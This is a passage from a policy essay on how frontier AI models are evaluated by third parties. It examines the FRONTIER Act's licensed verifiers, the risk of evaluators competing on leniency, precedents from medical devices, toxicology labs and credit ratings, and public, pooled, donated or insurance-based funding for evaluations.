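The most detailed US proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require each of the largest developers, probably about seven companies, to retain a licensed IVO. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the developer's safety framework and precautions kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines "acceptable" as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so two honest IVOs could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

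An organisation seeking a licence would have to show its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to judge every part of the plan adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if it departed from its plan enough to impair its work. Holding IVOs to their plans resembles the advance commitment that makes competition helpful in Lizzeri's model. But each IVO would write its own plan, so some adequate plans could be less demanding than others.

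The developer would choose its IVO. The bill bans tying auditors' pay to their findings in a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own frameworks, but its section on IVOs does not. That section leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations, which could add such a ban.

An IVO would have to send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. That would prevent a developer from suppressing a finished report, as Anthropic could have done under the terms of METR's May review. The developer could still press for changes to a draft, because the section doesn't bar an IVO from showing it one. The IVO would also have to disclose any important limits on its access or scope. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that officials thought too broad.

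The Under Secretary could order extra assessments at any time, including to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This is closer to Gujarat's back-checks than anything in the state laws described here. But the bill sets no minimum number of repeats and does not require a different IVO to do them. Seven developers reporting twice a year would produce 14 reports, so checking one in five, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would mean about three repeats a year.

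The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give IVOs a strong incentive to look for problems and report them. The incentive might be too strong, because an IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones hard to find. A careful IVO that missed something nobody could have found would also lose its licence, and that risk might keep good evaluators out of the market.

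The bill would give IVOs much more protection from lawsuits. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO that had assessed it only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since a catastrophe could cause billions of dollars of damage and few evaluators could pay even a small part of it. But lawsuits also force organisations to hand over documents, which might reveal that an IVO had ignored a warning. The section sets fines for developers that break its rules but none for IVOs, so an IVO would have little to lose except its licence and its reputation.

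Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entering the market and threats to their independence. It wouldn't have to record why developers change IVOs, though that would be the most direct evidence of whether IVOs compete by being lenient.

The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on AI developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois law among the bill's targets. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive. No revised bill had followed a week later, according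 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The article also reports that Lieu, a California Democrat, is drafting his own bill on AI testing and auditing.

Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, though the provisions the article describes look more like those of a June draft. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a Republican president could veto their AI legislation, and Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that its shape is still unclear. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects some bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

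### How the rules affect leniency competition

The table lists the likely effect of these rules on each of the five conditions for leniency competition. The entries are judgements, because nobody has yet assessed a model under any of these schemes.

| Condition | State laws signed in 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses its evaluator | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged, though the regulator can order extra assessments |
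| A favourable finding is valuable | More valuable in Connecticut and Illinois, little changed in California | More valuable, because the regulator receives it and can act on it |
| Evaluators differ in strictness | Slightly less, if minimum qualifications exclude the weakest | Less, because the regulator approves each IVO's methods |
| The developer can predict who will be easier | Perhaps easier, because California's IVOs must summarise their methods every year | Perhaps easier, because developers can read IVOs' published reports |
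| Readers cannot tell leniency from strictness | Little changed | Less true for the regulator, still largely true for the public |

Competence rules should exclude evaluators that don't know how to test a model. They would do little about Orr, which has qualified staff and sincerely believes that one attempt at each task is enough. In Gujarat, even certified audit firms were more lenient when hired by the plant they were auditing.

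The ban on payment tied to results is popular with legislators and easy to enforce, but it addresses an unusually crude form of the problem. A developer doesn't need to offer a bonus for a good finding if it can go elsewhere after a bad one, like the drivers in New York. A ban on financial interests would cover an evaluator that owned shares in a developer, but perhaps not one that sold the developer's products to its own clients, as Accenture does.

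None of these laws lets a regulator assign evaluators routinely, although assignment was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. Short of that, a legislature could make developers explain why they changed evaluators. When companies listed on US stock exchanges change financial auditors, they already have to disclose within four business days whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any recent disagreements about accounting. The former auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. If Northfield had to explain publicly why it left Hale for Orr, and Hale could reply, the switch itself would give readers a reason to be wary of Orr's findings.

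The FRONTIER Act would do the most to help detect leniency, because the Under Secretary would see unredacted reports from every IVO and could order repeat evaluations. A lenient evaluator whose licence was revoked would also lose all its clients at once, while one that was only exposed might keep some. But the Under Secretary would first have to discover the leniency, and with so few reports that might take years.

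### How high to set the bar

Technology trade associations called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A regulator that licensed only the best evaluators might therefore license just two or three. With fewer rivals, those evaluators should compete less on leniency, but they might become very dependent on their clients.

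A high bar to entry would reduce the incentive to be lenient, because it concentrates the work and makes each IVO less dependent on any one developer. If seven developers spread their work equally among seven IVOs, each IVO has one client. On the earlier assumption that a strict finding carries a 30% chance of losing the client, leniency is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 30%. If only three IVOs have licences, they average 2.3 clients each, and the threshold falls to about 13%. With a single IVO, it is 4%. Having fewer IVOs also gives a developer fewer alternatives if it dislikes a finding.

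That advantage disappears if other rules limit how many developers an IVO can serve. A strict version of the proposed ban on working inside two rivals at once, for example, would prevent three IVOs from serving seven developers. One developer might also spend far more on assessment than the rest, in which case an average of 2.3 clients per IVO would be falsely reassuring.

A high bar also makes it harder to take a licence away. If the Under Secretary revoked one of three licences, two or three developers would need a new IVO at once, and the remaining two IVOs might not have the staff to take them on. Financial auditing has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left four large international firms. In 2005, one of the four, KPMG, admitted wrongdoing over illegal tax shelters and agreed to pay $456 million, and US prosecutors agreed to defer charges against it. Many observers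 thought the prosecutors were reluctant to reduce the number of large firms to three.

If the bar for a licence were low, the regulator could more easily do without any one IVO, but more IVOs would compete for the same few clients. A regulator could try to avoid this trade-off by keeping its own staff to carry out the repeat assessments in the meantime when an IVO lost its licence.

### Medical devices before and after PIP

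The European Union has decades of experience with competing assessors that governments supervise and manufacturers pay. To sell most medical devices that carry more than a low risk, a manufacturer first needs a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a national authority has designated. The manufacturer can choose a notified body in any member state, and the certificate is valid in all of them. About 80 notified bodies were certifying medical devices in 2012.

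By then a scandal over breast implants had discredited the system. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. A British government review led by Bruce Keogh reported in 2012 that about 47,000 women in the UK had received them, and that they were roughly two to six times as likely to rupture as other implants. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, the notified body, a large German testing company called TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

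PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and nothing suggests that it chose the company for being lenient. But the case shows how little an assessor may have to do to satisfy the rules. The court held that the EU law of the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, inspect devices or examine business records. They had to investigate further only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, so a manufacturer that hid the evidence well could avoid closer scrutiny.

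Journalists found better evidence of competition through leniency in 2012. Deborah Cohen described in the BMJ how reporters posed as the makers of a fictitious artificial hip, similar in design to hips that had already harmed patients, and approached several notified bodies. At least one, in Slovakia, was willing to approve it. A manufacturer in any EU country could have used that body, so stricter bodies elsewhere would have done little to protect patients.

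The EU then strengthened supervision without changing who chose or paid the assessor. From 2013, teams that included experts from other countries and the European Commission helped to inspect notified bodies, so national authorities no longer judged their own countries' bodies alone. A 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. It also bars manufacturers from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and requires them to declare any earlier application that they withdrew or that another body refused. If a similar rule applied to AI, Northfield would have to tell Orr that Hale had already turned it down, and a regulator could find this out by asking to see the application.

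The tougher rules left fewer notified bodies. Under the old laws, the number fell below 60 within a few years, and by early 2023 only 36 had qualified under the 2017 regulation. The European Commission reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and received 1,990 certificates. The EU feared shortages of devices and postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028, depending on a device's risk. A law that made AI developers hire one of a handful of IVOs could create similar pressure to relax the requirement, particularly if a delayed assessment held up a valuable model.

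Nobody seems to have measured whether notified bodies became more accurate after the reforms, the way Duflo and colleagues measured Gujarat's auditors. The reforms probably removed some of the worst bodies, since several gave up or lost their designation. It is harder to say whether the remaining bodies are strict.

### Toxicology laboratories under good laboratory practice

Drug and pesticide makers have to show regulators that their products are safe, and they often pay contract laboratories to run the animal tests. In 1976, investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest such laboratories in the United States, had been inventing data. Regulators eventually judged 618 of 867 audited studies invalid, according to most histories of the case. A court convicted three of the laboratory's former managers of fraud in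 1983.

The FDA responded with rules called good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. A laboratory must write down its plan before a study begins, keep the raw data and tissue samples, and have staff not involved in the study check the work. Inspectors can later reconstruct what happened. The company whose product is being tested still chooses and pays the laboratory.

These rules make results much harder to invent, but they do not ensure that a laboratory's test can detect harm. In 2005, vom Saal and Hughes reviewed studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. They found that 94 of 104 government-funded studies reported significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that responds only weakly to oestrogen. A laboratory could use such a rat and still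 follow good laboratory practice perfectly, much as Orr could document its single attempt at each task.

The scientific dispute is less one-sided than it appears from those numbers. Small academic studies may be more likely to be published if they find an effect, and in 2018 a large FDA study run under good laboratory practice found few effects. But in 2023 Europe's food safety authority cut its estimate of a safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000. The rules on records did not settle which tests were sensitive enough, so regulators still had to argue about that.

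The FRONTIER Act would bring part of this system to AI by requiring IVOs to keep the material behind each report for at least five years. If that material included every prompt, answer and setting, a back-checker could re-mark the answers to see whether the IVO had been generous. The back-checker could not learn from the records what the model would have done in a test the IVO never ran, so the Under Secretary would also need to set minimum requirements for effort and scope, which the bill allows.

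Regulators can also punish a laboratory's clients. In May 2025, after finding falsified or otherwise invalid results from two Chinese laboratories that tested medical devices, the FDA said it would reject all their data until they fixed the problems. Manufacturers could no longer rely on the tests they had paid those laboratories for. The FRONTIER Act doesn't say what would happen to an IVO's earlier reports if it lost its licence. If every client had to repeat its recent assessments with another IVO, Northfield would have a reason of its own to avoid an IVO known to be lenient.

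## Paying evaluators from public, pooled or insurers' money

The new laws in California and Illinois, like the FRONTIER Act, let developers choose and pay their evaluators. Four other arrangements would take away at least one of those powers. Taxpayers could fund evaluators directly, developers could pay a compulsory levy into a shared pool, donors could cover the cost, or developers could be required to buy insurance from insurers that would lose money if an evaluation was wrong.

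| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who bears the cost of a wrong finding | What pressure remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The public | Politics, and the need for developers' cooperation |
| Levy with assignment | A public body | All large developers | The public, and the evaluator if a back-check exposes it | Lobbying of the public body, and favours outside the assessment |
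| Donations | The developer, from those that donors support | Donors | The public, and the evaluator if its reputation suffers | The need for access, and donors' own interests |
| Compulsory insurance | Usually the insurer, though the developer chooses the insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, up to the limit of the cover | Insurers' competition for developers' business |

### Government institutes

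UK AISI has by far the most public money. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, it received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million in October 2026.

Its US counterpart, CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of the British budget. A loan brought CAISI's funds to about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he told a House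 hearing CAISI needs about $100 million. At the same hearing, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more in the private sector.

Neither institute has regulatory powers. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Developers can still give evaluators extensive access voluntarily. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards.

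A government evaluator's salary depends on politicians rather than the developer. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out an executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, CAISI was still not publishing and had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

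Critics fear that the White House could mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, and officials may have good security reasons to keep some secret. It also isn't clear that the industry wanted this, since OpenAI had urged officials to preserve CAISI's role. But readers can no longer learn what CAISI found, just as if a developer had vetoed the report.

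Political pressure could also make findings harsher. Earlier in the year, the same administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. An official who disliked a company could pressure a government evaluator to find its model dangerous, while a developer paying for its own evaluation would have no reason to seek that finding.

UK AISI's problem has instead been getting access to models. In September, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models before a US review, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. UK AISI could do nothing about it, because it had only ever tested unreleased models by agreement.

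The British government also wants developers' help with other projects. OpenAI and Anthropic will give its new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is about three times UK AISI's annual budget. The credits are not for UK AISI, but the same ministers might not want it to embarrass the two companies providing them.

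Transformer points out that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, so the difference probably reflects resources more than leniency. UK AISI's findings suggest that a public evaluator can keep finding problems while depending on developers for access.

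Having two institutes also gives developers a choice. If both want early access to the same model and the developer has time for only one, each has some reason to be accommodating. A law requiring developers to give a government evaluator access would remove that reason, but not the political pressure.

### A levy on five developers

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes pooling developers' money in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. This would stop developers from paying their own evaluators directly. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, and members could stop contributing to a voluntary fund if they disliked the results.

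A compulsory levy would be safer. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, came closest to one. It would have let CAISI charge IVOs and large developers fees up to the cost of its work, and spend the money without annual approval from Congress. The fees would have paid for supervising evaluators, but not for the evaluations themselves.

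Suppose a law went further and covered five developers, called Northfield, Calder, Dunmore, Eastlake and Fenwick. The government has accredited four evaluators, Hale, Orr, Marsh and Lind, and a public body runs the scheme as follows.

1. The body sets a budget. Each developer needs one biology evaluation and one hacking evaluation a year, which makes ten, and the body will have two of the ten repeated. Twelve evaluations at $3 million each, plus $4 million to run the scheme, come to $40 million.
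2. It divides the bill according to what each developer spends on AI development. Northfield accounts for 40% of the total, so it pays $16 million, whatever evaluators say about its models.
3. The evaluators declare their skills and their business ties. Only Hale and Marsh can test biology, while Orr, Marsh and Lind can test hacking. Marsh also sells consulting to Northfield, and Lind's director owns shares in Calder, so the body rules out those two pairings.
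4. The body draws lots among the evaluators that remain for each job.
5. Each evaluator follows a test plan that the body has approved. It earns the same fee whatever it finds, and sends its report to the body and the developer on the same day.
6. Someone else repeats two of the evaluations, without seeing the first results. Evaluators whose work holds up get more assignments the following year.

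The cost should not be an obstacle. If each of the five developers spent only the FRONTIER Act's minimum on AI development, an average of $3.3 billion a year, $40 million would be about 0.24% of their combined annual spending.

Finding enough evaluators would be harder. Because Marsh can't evaluate Northfield, Hale has to test Northfield's biology risks every year, and the body can't assign the work by lot. After three years, Hale and Northfield will know each other as well as if Northfield had chosen Hale. Nobody else in the scheme can repeat Hale's test, so the body would need a government institute to do it. The body could instead refuse to accredit any evaluator that sells other services to developers. Marsh would then have to give up either its consulting or its evaluations, and if it gave up the evaluations, Hale would be the only biology evaluator left.

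The draw works better for hacking. Dunmore, Eastlake and Fenwick each have three possible evaluators, so with equal odds they would each get last year's evaluator about a third of the time. Northfield and Calder each have only two, so they would each get last year's evaluator half the time.

Secrecy creates another difficulty. If no evaluator may work inside two rivals at once, four evaluators could serve only four developers at a time. Developers could take turns, but one with a model ready in March won't want to wait until September. The body could let evaluators use a separate team for each developer, or pay for spare staff who would sometimes be idle. Either option would cost more than the budget above allows.

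The scheme would also need a law requiring developers to provide access, because an assigned evaluator can't do much if a developer takes three weeks to answer its requests. Developers could still put pressure on evaluators in other ways. They could lobby the body that assigns evaluators to drop one they disliked, or offer an evaluator's staff jobs and early access to models for unrelated research.

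King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensed IVOs competing for clients would have a reason to do excellent work, because no developer wants an evaluator with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Assignment weakens that incentive, since under the levy Lind would get its share of the work even if it were slow. But developers' dislike of slow and expensive evaluators does not give evaluators a reason to find more dangers. Paying evaluators for accuracy would, and the Gujarat trial suggests that this can make assessors more truthful, if someone can measure accuracy well enough to reward it.

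### The rating plan that the SEC never adopted

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies in this way after the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment from the Democrat Al Franken and the Republican Roger Wicker. It would have created a board, made up mostly of investors, to choose which agency gave each new structured product its first rating. The board would have considered methods such as a lottery or rotation, and reviewed the agencies' accuracy. Issuers would still have paid for the first rating, and could have bought further ratings from agencies they chose.

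Negotiators from the House and Senate weakened the plan before it became law. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the conflict of interest for up to two years. The SEC was then to create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". It had to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one, but the phrase "necessary or appropriate" allowed it not to create a system at all.

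The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended a discussion with interested parties, which the SEC held in May 2013. By then the market for new mortgage securities was much smaller, so there was less urgency. The SEC has never proposed an assignment rule. Opponents had argued that investors would think the government endorsed the assigned ratings, that weak agencies would receive work they had not earned, and that some agencies would have to rate products they did not understand. It was also unclear how to judge an agency's accuracy when defaults might take years.

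The SEC had also tried a milder remedy from 2010, when it began requiring an issuer that hired one agency to rate a structured product to make the same information available to the others, so that they could publish unsolicited ratings. They rarely did, presumably because nobody would pay them for the work. Giving more AI evaluators access to a model might achieve equally little unless someone pays for the testing.

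A law for AI evaluators could avoid the first of these failures by requiring the regulator to start assigning evaluators on a set date. The argument over accuracy would be harder to settle, because evaluators still disagree about how to measure what a model can do. Legislators should also be cautious about copying the right to buy extra ratings. If Hale was assigned to evaluate Northfield's model and reported an alarming finding, Northfield could hire Orr for a second opinion and publicize that one instead.

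### Donations and the donors' own interests

Donations can support at least one large evaluator. The commitments METR announced in August, even spread over four years, would give it more money a year than CAISI has now. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* asks funders to support more independent assessors, especially nonprofits. But Tech Policy Press considers philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to sustain a large evaluation industry. Donors can also leave gaps because they fund work on the risks that interest them, and they cannot force a developer to give evaluators access.

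Some of the main donors have invested in the companies that these evaluators assess. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports METR. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which has funded Apollo Research, also invested in that round.

A donor who has invested in Anthropic could lose money if an evaluator declared the company's models too dangerous to sell. Nothing public suggests that any of these donors has tried to influence a finding, and several of them became interested in AI evaluation because the technology worried them. Their worry could push an evaluator towards alarm instead of leniency. An evaluator with many unconnected donors would be less exposed to both pressures, but large grants for this work come from a fairly small group of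 people who have known one another for years.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

In all the arrangements described so far, the people who pay for an evaluation lose little if it is wrong. The essay in AI Frontiers, by a writer at the Institute for Law and AI, proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer would stand to lose its own capital if it misjudged the risk.

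Suppose Northfield has to carry $300 million of cover, and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 2% a year. The insurer would pay out an average of $6 million a year. If a lenient evaluator persuades the insurer that the chance is 1%, and it charges $3 million a year, it will lose an average of $3 million a year. The insurer therefore has a reason to hire an evaluator that looks hard for problems. It also has a reason to avoid one that exaggerates them, because Northfield could then find a cheaper policy elsewhere.

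Insurers have paid for strict testing before. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers have funded for decades and whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design. The arrangement resembles a levy because insurers share the cost and no carmaker can choose an easier tester. It benefits the public, although the insurers are only protecting their profits.

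A post from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, explains why an insurer may care more about safety than its clients do. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. Similarly, an insurer that covered most frontier developers would benefit from research that made all their models safer. But this is a reason to have only one or two large insurers, and they would compete less on price.

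Insurance has worked best where accidents are common enough to provide useful statistics. CSIS cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. Insurers don't know how large the worst loss could be or how often losses will occur, and they can't see how their clients use and control AI. Much of the CSIS report is about businesses that use AI, but developers' risks are, if anything, harder to estimate, because there are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

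Losses may also exceed any cover on offer. Specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per client, and OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million in total. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan counts more than $1 billion of property damage as a catastrophe, so even the smallest such loss would be over three times OpenAI's reported cover. Insurers would pay the same $300 million whether the damage was $1 billion or $100 billion, so they have no financial reason to pay an evaluator to tell those two risks apart, although that is what the public most needs to know. Compulsory insurance also does nothing about harm for which a court would not hold the developer liable.

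Several proposals would spread the largest losses more widely:

- Trout (2024) would have the government run a compulsory disaster insurance programme and charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power it used. Developers could not reduce a fee like that by finding a lenient evaluator, but they could not reduce it by making a safer model either.
- CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop like the one for nuclear accidents, to cover losses too large for private insurers. Taxpayers would then bear more of the cost of an insurer's bad judgement.
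- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn regular payments but can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Those investors would want accurate evaluations, but only of the events that the bond covers.

Insurers also compete for clients. When several want Northfield's business, the one that quotes the lowest premium will often have underestimated the risk. A car insurer that makes this mistake sees the claims within months, but if Northfield's chance of a major claim is 2% a year, its insurer has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. For most of that time, an insurer that relied on a lenient evaluator would look more successful than its careful rival, and the managers who won the contract could have collected their bonuses and retired. There seems to be no study of whether insurers compete by being lenient about AI risk,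 but the history of cyber insurance is not encouraging. CSIS says it took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security that would have let insurers reduce the risk as well as price it.

Evaluators could carry insurance too. Partnership on AI recommends that professional bodies require assessors to have indemnity cover once insurers are ready to sell it. An evaluator that had often missed dangers would then pay higher premiums, and might have to charge more than a careful rival. But this works only if people can sue evaluators for mistakes, and the FRONTIER Act would block most such lawsuits against IVOs.

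Insurers would still need outside evaluators, because few have staff who can test a frontier model. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs partly so that insurers can rely on their assessments. The evaluator's incentives would depend on who hired it. An insurer would have reason to avoid Orr, because Orr attempts each task only once. But if Northfield could choose the evaluator and use the certificate to ask for a discount, it would have a new reason to hire Orr.
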